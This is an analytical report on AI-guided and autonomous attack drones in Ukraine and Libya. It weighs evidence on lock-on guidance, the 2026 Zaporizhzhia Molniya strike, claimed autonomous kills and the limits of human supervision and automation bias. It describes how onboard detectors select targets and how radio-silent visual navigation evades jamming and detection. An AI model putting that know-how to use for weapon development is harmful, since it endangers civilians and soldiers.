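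The Fourth Law itself claims a more modest improvement of two to four times as many successful missions for 10 percent more cost, according to Resilience Media. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company and its partner claimed the same two- to fourfold increase for a new drone with the TFL-1. If an ordinary pilot succeeds 10 to 15 percent of the time, as CSIS's frontline interviewees said, this would mean a success rate of 20 to 60 percent, which is consistent with the Nemesis pilot's estimate.

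| Who supplied the figure | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, operators and manufacturers, to CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews, with no test described |
| The Fourth Law | Not given | 2–4 times the manual rate | Company claim |
| Frontline unit, relayed by Velhan | Not given | 10 of 10 | First launches |
| Nemesis pilot, relayed by Velhan | Not given | About 10 of 20 | First strikes |

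None of these is a controlled comparison, in which similar crews attack similar targets under the same jamming, with and without the module. The figures may also measure different things. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, of which 60 get close enough to lock on and 45 hit. The success rate is 75 percent of locks but only 45 percent of launches, and a developer could honestly report the first figure while a brigade reports the second.

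Many drones may fail before they lock onto a target. A Ukrainian manufacturer told ISW in May 2025 that crews struggled to bring quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target, and that the drones had trouble following moving targets. The manufacturer called the technology "raw", though it usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. CSIS notes that current systems will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where it is most vulnerable, so the tank may still be able to fight.

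ISW judged in June 2025 that neither side was using drones with automatic guidance at scale, but the technology has spread since then. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on Ukrainian FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance. Wide use suggests that units find the guidance worth having, but it doesn't show how often the drones hit their targets. A $75 module on a $500 drone pays for itself if it raises the success rate from 15 to just over 17 percent.

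### The Lancet-3's lock-on failures and what has changed

Russia's Lancet-3 had trouble with lock-on in its first months of use. From autumn 2023, videos of its operators' screens often showed the words "target locked" and a box that moved with the target. ISW reports that combat footage published in late January 2024 shows a Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris.

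In mid-February the journalist David Hambling noticed that the box and the message had disappeared from about two weeks of new videos. He concluded that Russia had released the software too early and withdrawn it. In *The revolution that wasn't*, Breaking Defense's follow-up to his analysis, three specialists considered this plausible or likely, but one of them doubted that it could be independently confirmed. A box can also appear on the screen when software is only highlighting the target for a pilot, not steering the drone. The footage therefore shows a drone leaving its marked target but does not establish why, and one video cannot show how often this happened.

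SOFX's *Russia's Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024) reported on 1 March that the Lancet's display had changed again and now showed the names of vehicles instead of a general "target lock". This suggests that the developers had added recognition to tracking. A system that can tell a vehicle from debris has some chance of detecting that its lock has slipped off the target, if the guidance software uses that information.

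The Lancet's manufacturer, ZALA, has since described a more capable weapon. In August 2025 it told www1.ru (2025) that once an operator points to an object, the Lancet follows it automatically, even if it is moving fast. Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта способность «Ланцета» довести атаку до конца даже без участия человека* (2026) reports that ZALA said in June 2026 that the system marks possible targets, locks on after the operator confirms one, and can complete the attack if the link breaks.

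Ukrainian military intelligence gave a more cautious account in March 2026. It said that an operator guides the Lancet in real time and that Russia is trying to add elements of autonomous targeting (ArmyInform, *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the operator flies the drone until it locks onto the target. Neither side has published a failure rate, so outsiders can't tell whether ZALA has fixed the problem seen in 2024.

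### What can change in 20 seconds

A drone that locks on from 500 metres and flies at 25 metres per second reaches a stationary target in 20 seconds. In that time, a person walking at an ordinary pace covers 28 metres, enough to leave a house and reach a vehicle parked outside. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 280 metres. A soldier can drop a weapon and raise both hands in two or three seconds.

The pilot may lose control well before impact. CSIS reports that the portable jammers Russia uses to protect valuable equipment have a range of about 200 to 300 metres. If the link fails 300 metres from the target, the pilot has had 8 seconds since the lock to change the decision, and the drone flies for another 12 seconds before impact.

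Circumstances have more time to change when the target is moving away from the drone. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second starts 500 metres behind a truck driving directly away at 15 metres per second, it needs 50 seconds to catch the truck, which travels 750 metres in that time. The pilot may have approved the attack when the truck was on an empty road, but the drone may strike it in a village.

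Longer lock-on ranges also extend this period. DroneXL (2026) reports that an operator can mark a target up to 1,000 metres from a newer drone that uses The Fourth Law's guidance, which doubles the period from 20 to 40 seconds. A longer range helps the drone lock on before it encounters jamming, so developers have a good military reason to keep increasing it.

The table compares what the pilot can do once the drone is close to its target.

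| Arrangement | Can the pilot see a change? | Can the pilot stop the strike? | What happens if the pilot does nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-on, link working | Yes, after a delay | Only if the software allows it | The drone strikes |
| Lock-on, video only | Yes, after a delay | No | The drone strikes |
| Lock-on, no link | Only through another drone's camera | No | The drone strikes |
| Manual flight by radio, link working | Yes, after a delay | Yes, by steering away | The drone may miss |
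| Manual flight by radio, no link | Only through another drone's camera | No | The drone usually crashes or misses |
| Manual flight by fibre-optic cable | Yes | Yes, by steering away | The drone may miss |

Even with a working link, the pilot has less than the full 20 seconds to stop the strike. If the video and the command together take three seconds to travel and the pilot needs two seconds to react, the pilot can't respond in time to anything that changes in the last five seconds, during which the drone covers the final 125 metres.

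### Accuracy and the chance to abort

The humanitarian argument for lock-on guidance is that fewer armed drones land away from their targets. At a success rate of 15 percent, a unit has almost six failures for every hit, and some of those drones fall with their explosives near bystanders. At 75 percent, it has one failure for every three hits. Guidance also relieves a tired or poorly trained pilot of the hardest part of the flight.

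Jamming stops a pilot from seeing and responding to a surrender whether the drone is flown manually or has lock-on guidance, so a supporter can fairly argue that jamming, not the software, takes away the chance to abort. However, the software affects what the drone does next. A manually flown drone usually misses, so jamming may accidentally spare someone who has just surrendered, while a drone with lock-on guidance continues towards that person. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian systems can lock on to personnel as well as vehicles, and a tracker that follows a soldier's image would not stop just because the soldier raised their hands.

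Better accuracy helps only if the target is still the right one at impact. If a civilian has climbed into a targeted truck, a more accurate drone is more likely to kill that civilian.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects trade off. Suppose that in 2 percent of attacks, something changes after the pilot has chosen the target that means the strike should be stopped. Pilots who fly manually notice and abort in half of those cases, and 15 percent of the flights they don't abort hit the target. Then 1,000 manual flights produce about 150 hits, of which 1.5 on average should not have happened. If each miss also has a 1 in 500 chance of hurting a bystander, the roughly 840 misses add 1.7 cases of harm, for a combined total of 3.2 mistaken hits and harmful misses.

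With lock-on guidance that has a 75 percent success rate and no link after the lock, the unit needs only 200 flights for the same 150 hits. In four of those flights the situation changes after the lock, and because nobody can abort, three still hit, causing harm. The 50 misses add 0.1 cases of harm, for a total of 3.1, almost the same as for manual flight. If such changes were twice as common, lock-on guidance would do more harm than manual flight, with 6.1 cases against 4.7. If misses were twice as dangerous instead, manual flight would do more, with 4.9 cases against 3.2.

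No public source gives either of those rates, so it remains unproven whether lock-on guidance reduces civilian harm overall. The answer probably varies by place. Misses are more dangerous in a town than in an empty field, but bystanders are also more likely to appear there, and the situation near the target changes faster. The comparison also assumes that a unit stops at 150 hits. If it still launches 1,000 drones, it will hit five times as many targets, and more of those hits will be ones a pilot would have wanted to stop.

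Armies can avoid jamming and still be able to abort a strike if they control drones through fibre-optic cable, as long as the target is within the cable's reach. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The Guard's pilots can still turn these drones away in the last seconds if the cable holds.

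## Drones that choose the final target themselves

A drone with lock-on guidance or a fibre-optic cable strikes a target that a pilot has picked. If nobody picks the target and the drone has no link to a pilot, software has to bring the drone to the right area and choose a target there. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing such drones over the city of Zaporizhzhia, and that one of them killed three people in July 2026.

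### Finding the way without a link

Most drones find their position from satellite signals, which are weak and easy to jam. Without them, an autopilot can estimate its position from its speed, its heading and the time since launch, but small errors build up. Suppose the autopilot can't measure a side wind that pushes the drone off course at 2 metres per second. At 25 metres per second, a 14 km flight takes 560 seconds, and the drone ends up more than a kilometre to one side of its target.

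Visual navigation corrects this drift by comparing camera images with stored images of the ground. Before the flight, people load pictures of the route, with coordinates, into the drone's computer. During the flight, software looks for the place in those pictures that best matches the camera image, such as a road junction or a bend in a river. A match gives the drone's position, and the autopilot corrects its course. The process uses no outside signal, so radio noise can't disrupt it.

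Navigating by matching the ground to stored pictures works badly where there are few landmarks, such as over open water or large fields of a single crop. It can also fail when the ground no longer looks like the pictures, for example after snow or heavy shelling. A bad match can bring the drone to the wrong street, whereas the same kind of distribution shift can make an object detector miss an object or mark the wrong one.

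The US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile was already matching camera images with stored ones by the late 1980s, so this kind of guidance is not new in principle, but it has become cheaper. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that the Nvidia computers found in several Russian weapons cost only a few hundred dollars.

A drone can navigate visually without choosing its own target. It could follow stored images to a set of coordinates and dive there, much as a Shahed does.

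### Selecting an object from a list of classes

To choose a target, the drone needs an object detector and a list of object classes to attack, which people load before launch. When the drone nears the target area, the detector searches the camera images for those classes. If several objects score above its threshold, the software needs a rule for picking one, such as taking the highest score or the nearest object. The software then steers the drone into that object as lock-on guidance does, except that no pilot has marked the object.

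Planners take a much smaller risk of a wrong choice when they send a drone to one known site than when they let it search a district, even with identical software. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of fuel tanks and wrongly flags 2 percent of all other objects. In a yard with 5 tanks and 15 other objects, it flags 4.5 tanks and 0.3 other objects on average, so about 94 percent of its detections are right. If the drone searches a neighbourhood with the same 5 tanks and 1,995 other objects, the detector also flags about 40 objects that are not tanks, and only about 10 percent of its detections are right.

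This protection depends on accurate navigation. If the drone arrives at the wrong place, its detector may still find an object of a target class there.

### What people still decide

People still decide to launch the attack. They choose the place, the time and the class of target, and someone sets the detector's threshold and the boundaries of the search. These choices can limit the drone to a narrow range of targets ("a propane tank at this gas station") or allow a very wide one ("anything in this stretch of the front").

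The operators no longer choose the particular object the drone strikes, and nobody checks that the software has identified it correctly or can call off the strike. Nobody can call off a Shahed on a programmed route either, but its planners at least know the exact point it will hit.

The human decision to strike also rests on older information. At 90 km/h, a pilot using lock-on guidance from 500 metres makes the last free choice about 20 seconds before impact. A drone that flies 14 km at the same speed with no link arrives more than nine minutes after launch. A planner who saw an empty forecourt before launch cannot call off the strike if a bus has since stopped there.

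Kramer reports an argument in favour of such weapons: an unguided bomb or shell just falls, while a weapon with AI can check what is there before it strikes. The argument has some merit on accuracy. If wind or a navigation error brings a drone 50 metres off its mark, a detector can steer it back to the tank, while a drone without one hits whatever is at the wrong spot. But a detector trained only on tanks has no class for people, so a crowd next to the tank would not affect its choice unless developers had also designed the software to recognise people and hold back.

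### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

In May 2026, Russia began testing AI-guided versions of its Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine about 14 km from the front. The Molniya is a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing drone that looks like a model aeroplane. On 3 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had started using the autonomous version over the city on a large scale. He added that drone detectors no longer offered protection (DSnews, 2026). Many detectors find drones by their radio signals, and these drones send none.

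Three days later, about half a dozen drones flew towards the city together, and air defence officials detected no radio signals from any of them. People had programmed one to fly to a particular gas station. On its approach it failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near a group of people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died before or soon after doctors at a hospital examined her. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died later of their wounds. These details come from Kramer's investigation and from DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws on it.

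Kramer's sources were Ukrainian air defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others. They told him that no pilot flew the drone and that its software chose the exact target once it was close to the gas station. The target was "most likely" propane tanks, because the software had been trained to recognise and attack them.

Local officials said the tests had concentrated on pumps and tanks at gas stations and on military recruitment offices, and that they didn't know why. The city's acting mayor told CNN that Russian drones hit gas stations 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, killing four people. That figure doesn't separate self-targeting drones from piloted ones, but it suggests that Russian commanders had chosen gas stations as a type of target and were using more than one means to hit them. The software on the 6 July drone could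 at most choose between objects at a site that people had already decided to attack.

The drone killed the three victims by flying into a building, which a piloted drone or a Shahed can also do. Many headlines imply a different cause, but nobody has suggested that the software classed the victims as targets. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well the detector distinguished tanks from other objects. It does show that a drone with no link can fail before it reaches its target, and that nobody can then steer it away from people on the ground.

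### What the wreckage can prove

The officials' conclusion rests on several findings, each of which supports a different part of it.

| Finding | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas and no radio signals | No pilot steered the drones by radio | Whether they simply flew to fixed coordinates |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drones could analyse images on board | What they used the analysis for |
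| Stored images of the terrain | The software could navigate by landmarks | How it picked the final point |
| Code that lists types of target | The software could recognise and attack objects such as propane tanks | What it recognised on a particular flight |

The missing antennas and the code, which lists target classes, are together good evidence that the designers meant the software to make the final choice. The list alone could also belong to a system in which a pilot confirms each target, but a pilot cannot confirm anything by radio if the drone has no antenna. The Jetson computer is much weaker evidence than the code, because a drone flying to preprogrammed coordinates could use it for visual navigation alone, although DroneXL argues that such a drone would have no use for it.

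Investigators could read the images and code because the computer's contents were not encrypted. It is less clear which drone the computer came from. Kramer writes that the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" was readable. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* refers to modules from this attack and from intact test drones, while The Insider places the computers in the wreckage of "other Russian drones". Officials showed Kramer's team two Russian test drones that had failed to explode, and the team photographed the computers inside. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the published article shows no wreckage from the fatal drone.

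If the readable computer came from another Molniya, it shows how that type of drone works. The conclusion about the fatal drone would then depend on it being the same type, being part of a group that sent no radio signals, and being in the city where Russia was running the tests. The inference is reasonable, and I expect most investigators would accept it, but it is weaker than evidence from the fatal drone's own computer.

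Ukrainian officials are also the only source for what the code contains. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin, which supports the account of the hardware but not of the software. Russia had not acknowledged the incident when Gizmodo published *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Ukraine could strengthen its case considerably by letting outside engineers examine the code.

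Even authentic code shows only what the designers built the software to do. It doesn't record the drone's last seconds. The building may have blocked the camera's view of the station, in which case the drone could have crashed before its software selected anything. DroneXL therefore overstates the evidence when it calls the code "proof of what the hardware was doing". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon to Kramer more modestly, as a preprogrammed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track specific objects.

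### Russia's V2U drone

Russia tried self-targeting on the V2U drone before using it on the Molniya. Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings on the V2U in June 2025. According to DroneXL's coverage at the time, the drone had a Jetson Orin computer on a Chinese circuit board that matched live camera images with stored terrain data so that it could fly through satellite jamming.

DroneXL, citing the New York Times, reports that Russia tested self-targeting on the V2U for several months before the Molniya flights began in May 2026. On some V2U missions, though, a person picked the target and the software handled only the last stretch of the flight. Because the same aircraft can work either way, an investigator who finds a wrecked V2U with a Jetson inside can't tell from the hardware whether a person or the software chose its target.

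Beskrestnov wrote in July 2026 that Russia was using the V2U to train its neural network. He may have meant that images from V2U flights helped train the software the Molniya now carries. That would explain why the cheaper drone followed so soon, but his post was too short to confirm that he meant this.

Ukrainian investigators have found the same Nvidia computer in a Shahed variant and in the S-71M Monochrome cruise missile. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) says some Shahed variants can recognise targets and switch to new ones. The computer makes this possible, but finding one in a wreck is weak evidence that the weapon recognised or switched targets in flight.

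### The claim that ten Ukrainian drones killed soldiers

The other much-reported case comes from the Ukrainian side. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described it at a press event that Ukraine's embassy organised in London, in an interview New Scientist published on 10 June 2026. He said a Ukrainian unit had once tested ten quadcopters that flew to a section of the front, switched to what he called "Terminator mode", then searched for targets and attacked whatever they found.

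Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* gives the fullest account of the interview. The drones flew three to five kilometres and had no link of any kind, so nobody saw what they attacked. The unit later sent piloted drones to check the area, and Kokhanovskyy said the results included "a couple of soldiers and one truck". He added that he had not been there himself and that the test never led to wider use.

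If the account is accurate, this test left much more of the choice of target to software than the Zaporizhzhia strike did. Russian planners chose one gas station and, it seems, a few types of object to target, whereas the Ukrainian unit chose an area and let the drones attack anything in it, including any Ukrainian soldier or civilian.

The evidence that the ten quadcopters killed anyone is thin. It consists of one man's report of what other people concluded from what they saw after the test. Piloted drones found bodies, but on one of the most heavily shelled parts of the front, where artillery, mines and other drones were also killing people. Film of the same ground just before the test would make it much easier to connect the bodies with the quadcopters.

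Retellings of the interview also disagree with one another:

- **Date.** Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) gives 2024, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says around the middle of that year. But Glavnoe places the test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar during counteroffensive operations. Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were the ones attacking at Chasiv Yar.
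- **Maker.** AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* calls the drones Kokhanovskyy's own aircraft, while *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* says that Aero Center was not involved.
- **Result.** Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two dead soldiers and leaves out the truck. It also says that a manufacturer "confirmed" the killings, which is too strong a word for someone who wasn't present.

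Some of these differences may be harmless. "A couple" often means two, and people are often vague about whether something happened two or three years ago. The differences still make the claim harder to check, because an investigator would need the right month and unit to look for records. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Ukraine's rules ban attacks of this kind.

Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so his impressive story calls for caution. But his country officially forbids what he described and the army did not adopt it, so it would be an odd way to promote his drones. The modest result also sounds more like a real test than an invented one. Ten drones hit one truck and killed perhaps two soldiers, which is at most about three successes in ten unless the piloted drones missed some of the damage. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic concluded from the test that keeping people in the loop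 must be more effective militarily. That is possible, but the danger to Ukraine's own troops could equally explain why the unit stopped.

### Ukrainian tests in Crimea

Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times in late July 2026 about newer Ukrainian tests of fully autonomous drones. Meduza reports that the tests took place in Russian-occupied Crimea and involved AI systems that select targets independently.

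Fedorov was in a position to know, and he had little reason to invent a statement that is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's official policy. It also fits what he said before leaving office. In an article archived by the AI Incident Database, Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, said that Ukraine was trying to stimulate "every stage of autonomy".

But published accounts of his remarks omit most of the details needed to compare these tests with the Zaporizhzhia strike, such as the type of drone, the classes of target and the size of the search area. They also differ on the outcome. Meduza says no deaths have been reported, while Gizmodo says there were no civilian casualties, which does not rule out dead or wounded soldiers. Russia has many radars, air defence launchers and aircraft in Crimea, and a drone that looks only for large military equipment at a base poses a much smaller risk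 to civilians than one that looks for propane tanks in a city. No public source shows which kind of target Ukraine chose.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Claims that a drone has killed on its own date back to at least 2021. In March of that year, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported on fighting in 2020 between the UN-recognised government and Khalifa Haftar's forces. The panel wrote that drones had hunted down and "remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating convoys and troops. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives. It called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and said that such systems could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

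The panel's report did not establish that a drone had hunted people down without orders, although many news outlets interpreted it that way. It listed the Kargu-2 alongside ordinary armed drones and other loitering munitions, without identifying which of them carried out any particular attack. It described what the Kargu-2 could do without a link to an operator, but it did not show that anyone in Libya had used it that way. It also did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2.

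There is also some doubt about whether the Kargu-2 can choose its own target. Its manufacturer, STM, advertises machine learning and an autonomous mode but has never publicly demonstrated this ability. In STM's promotional videos, an operator selects the target and the drone performs only the final dive. A drone using this method, called lock-on guidance, can also finish an attack after losing its link to the operator. The panel may have had better information than it published, but its description fits both lock-on guidance and autonomous target selection.

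### How the cases compare

| Case | Best evidence that software chose the target | Main weakness | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Recovered computers with readable code, and no antennas | Only Ukrainian officials have described the code | Three civilians |
| V2U, before May 2026 | Recovered computers and reports of test flights | People chose the target on some flights | None |
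| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Statement by a former defence minister | Almost no detail | None |
| Ten Ukrainian quadcopters, 2023 or 2024 | A developer's account | He was not present, and there was no video | "A couple of soldiers" |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | A UN panel's description of the weapon | No evidence that anyone used the capability | None established |

The Molniya case is the strongest because it has physical evidence that other people could in principle re-examine. It is also the only case in which it is certain that a drone killed people. The remaining uncertainty is about what the software did on the way to the target.

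The evidence for Crimea and the ten quadcopters is testimony. Fedorov's carries more weight because he ran the ministry responsible and claimed less. The Libyan case has the most authoritative source, a UN panel's report, but the panel made a narrower statement than people usually attribute to it, and its report is not evidence for what newspapers added.

### Why every "first" depends on a definition

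Reports have described both the Zaporizhzhia strike and the Kokhanovskyy test as a first, but whether either was first depends on what the writer counts.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Russia has killed Ukrainian civilians since 2022 with Shaheds, which have no human in the loop either when they fly a programmed route. The claim makes sense only if "a human in the loop" means that a person chose the final target.

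Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report on Ukraine's autonomous drones, told Kramer more carefully that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system causing civilian deaths. Her claim covers only Russian drones, which excludes Libya and the Ukrainian test. It also excludes the deaths of soldiers and allows for earlier cases that nobody has recorded. With those limits, it is probably right. Dubow (2026) omits all three limits from the headline, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, but writes in the text that the strike may be the first case of its kind for Russia.

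A stricter test would require that software selected a person as its target. The Zaporizhzhia strike fails this test because the drone was apparently targeting propane tanks and killed people it had not selected. The ten quadcopters would pass if Kokhanovskyy's account is true, and the Kargu-2 might have passed three or four years earlier if somebody used it as the panel described. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) repeats New Scientist's headline, which presents both open questions as settled.

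Under the US definition, the first killing could have happened much earlier, because the definition covers air-defence systems that engage targets automatically while a person supervises, and armed forces have had those for decades. The directive that contains the definition excludes mines and classes fire-and-forget homing missiles as semi-autonomous. Bondar's own CSIS report uses a stricter definition. It reserves full autonomy for systems that can pursue goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable environments, and it found none on the battlefield in Ukraine. A drone that looks for one type of tank at one gas station would hardly meet that standard, so under this definition the first case may not have happened yet.

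Any list of known cases is also likely to be incomplete. Small Wars Journal notes that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. Investigators learned how the Molniya's software worked partly because some of the drones failed to explode. A drone that detonates usually destroys its own computer, and if it sends no video, even the unit that launched it may never find out what it hit.

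## What human supervision achieves in practice

Most attack drones in Ukraine still strike only what a person has approved. CSIS found human oversight "critical in engagement decisions" on the Ukrainian side. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at ISW, said in April 2026 that Russian operators also choose the target, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. How many mistakes this approval prevents depends on what the person can see, how much time they have and whether a refusal would change anything.

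### What a supervisor needs

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity and a short enough reaction time to deal with obstacles. The paper is about AI and society in general, but the loop fits a drone strike well. A supervisor needs a picture good enough to judge the target, enough time to judge it, and a working way to stop the drone.

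The supervisor also needs the authority to refuse a strike. A pilot who notices a mistake and has a stop button still has no control if orders require the strike to go ahead or if refusing brings punishment. This condition is the hardest for outsiders to check because it depends on orders and habits inside a unit.

All four conditions have to hold at once. A pilot with perfect video can't intervene if commands don't reach the drone, and even a perfect link doesn't help if the pilot has only half a second to look. The table applies the conditions to the two supervised arrangements.

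| Condition | In the loop, before the pilot approves | On the loop, link working | On the loop, link lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Live video, maps and other drones | Live video, after a delay | At best, another drone's video |
| Time | As long as the drone can wait | The seconds left before impact | Irrelevant, since no command arrives |
| Means to intervene | Withholding approval | A stop command | None |
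| Authority to refuse | Depends on orders | Depends on orders | Has no effect |

An advantage of in-the-loop control is that the drone does not strike if the supervisor is confused, distracted or cut off, whereas a supervisor on the loop has to act in time to prevent a strike.

### What a Bumblebee crew approves

The Bumblebee is a quadcopter supplied to Ukraine by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), by C. J. Chivers, describes how a pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, of Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, used one in an attack. A surveillance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses at the edge of an occupied village, and Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. Bober compared the Bumblebee's camera image with a digital map and agreed they had the right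 building. Lipa then flipped a switch that handed control to the drone's software. The drone lost its connection on the way down and hit an outside wall.

Until Lipa flipped the switch, the crew met the conditions fairly well. They had two sources of information besides the map, impact was not imminent, and they could have prevented the strike by leaving the switch alone. Once the link failed, they could do nothing. They could also check only whether this was the right building, not who was inside. Another drone filmed the impact, but it was still unclear whether the strike had harmed any soldiers.

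The Bumblebee's software can also suggest targets. Pilots told Chivers that it draws bright green squares around soldiers, vehicles, bunkers and other drones, often before the pilot has spotted them. The pilot must still designate a target before the drone attacks, and one test pilot said a human should make the final judgement.

Khartia soldiers said in March 2026 that the Bumblebee can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua. They may have meant only that it can finish an attack after losing its link, as it did at the warehouse. They could also have meant a newer version that selects its own targets, which would give the crew a very different role.

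### On-the-loop control without a link

When an on-the-loop drone loses its link, its software receives no signal, whether the supervisor approves of the strike or is trying to stop it. The supervisor may still be legally responsible for the strike but can no longer affect it, and so has control in name only.

The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, told Chivers that it had developed quadcopters that can attack Russian soldiers with or without a human in the loop. He said remote pilots can abort attacks on targets the software has selected, but if communications fail, the drones could hunt alone. Chivers found it unclear whether this was happening yet. A unit could truthfully describe such a drone as supervised at takeoff, but jamming may end that supervision just before the drone picks someone to attack. This would not be rare, since flying without a constant live link has become fairly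 common in Ukraine, according to Small Wars Journal.

Accounts of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, differ on whether a weak signal could shift the choice of target from a pilot to software. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, people piloted the drones remotely, but if the signal lagged or failed, onboard software trained on images of bombers took over and struck when the camera picture matched a target. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that the AI mainly stabilised the drones and made no decisions about targets.

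Engineers could reverse the default, so that a drone breaks off its attack unless it keeps receiving permission. The drone would then stop if its supervisor did not respond or if its signal were jammed. Armies buy this software to get through jamming, so they have little reason to accept that default near the front. The drawback would be smaller for fibre-optic drones, because radio jamming doesn't affect their control link.

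### Automation bias

Even with a working link, a supervisor may approve a bad target because the software suggested it. This tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough is called automation bias.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports two experiments that simulated decisions about whether to kill. Participants identified a target as an enemy or a civilian ally, received a robot's opinion, and could then change their answer. The robot's opinions were random, so participants would have done best to ignore them. In both experiments, the opinions made participants' answers about 20 percent less accurate.

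People whose first answer was right were more confident and less likely to change it. They were also less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian than one of an enemy. The researchers suggest that bad advice may be less likely to persuade people to do harm than to hold back. If that carries over to combat, supervisors would resist the most dangerous kind of error better than the average result implies.

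However, the participants made their own judgement before they received the advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), an experiment that compares the US Military Academy with the general public, uses the same order. Its participants see ten aircraft and use the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the tail to decide whether each is friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst recommends an answer only after they decide.

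A Bumblebee pilot often works in the opposite order, seeing the green square before making a judgement. The pilot then has no earlier judgement to defend, so the bias could be stronger than in these experiments. Someone quoted by Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, said in October 2026 that the AI can mark a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. A pilot who cannot see the target has nothing to check the square against. Flying closer would help, but may expose the drone to jamming.

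Other evidence suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found none also used experts on suitable tasks. (The subgroups of the nine add up to ten, so the counts are slightly off, but the pattern is clear.)

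Drone pilots should resemble the second group more than the online workers, because they are experts and a wrong approval can waste a drone or kill soldiers on their own side. But they also work tired, under fire and short of time. Marina Miron, who researches military AI at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that commanders under time pressure often do what the AI suggests (republished in Dominican Republic Post, *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’*, 2026). *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues, without testing it experimentally, that a pilot rushing through a list of suggested targets could overlook a civilian aircraft that the software had wrongly tagged as a threat. Nobody has shown whether expertise or pressure has the larger effect on a pilot choosing among suggested targets.

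For now, many Ukrainian operators distrust the software because they have seen it fail. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartia Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that trees confuse it and that it can mistake puddles for vehicles. He finds it most useful when a target is already burning. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said in 2026 that it still missed "quite a lot of stuff" that people could see.

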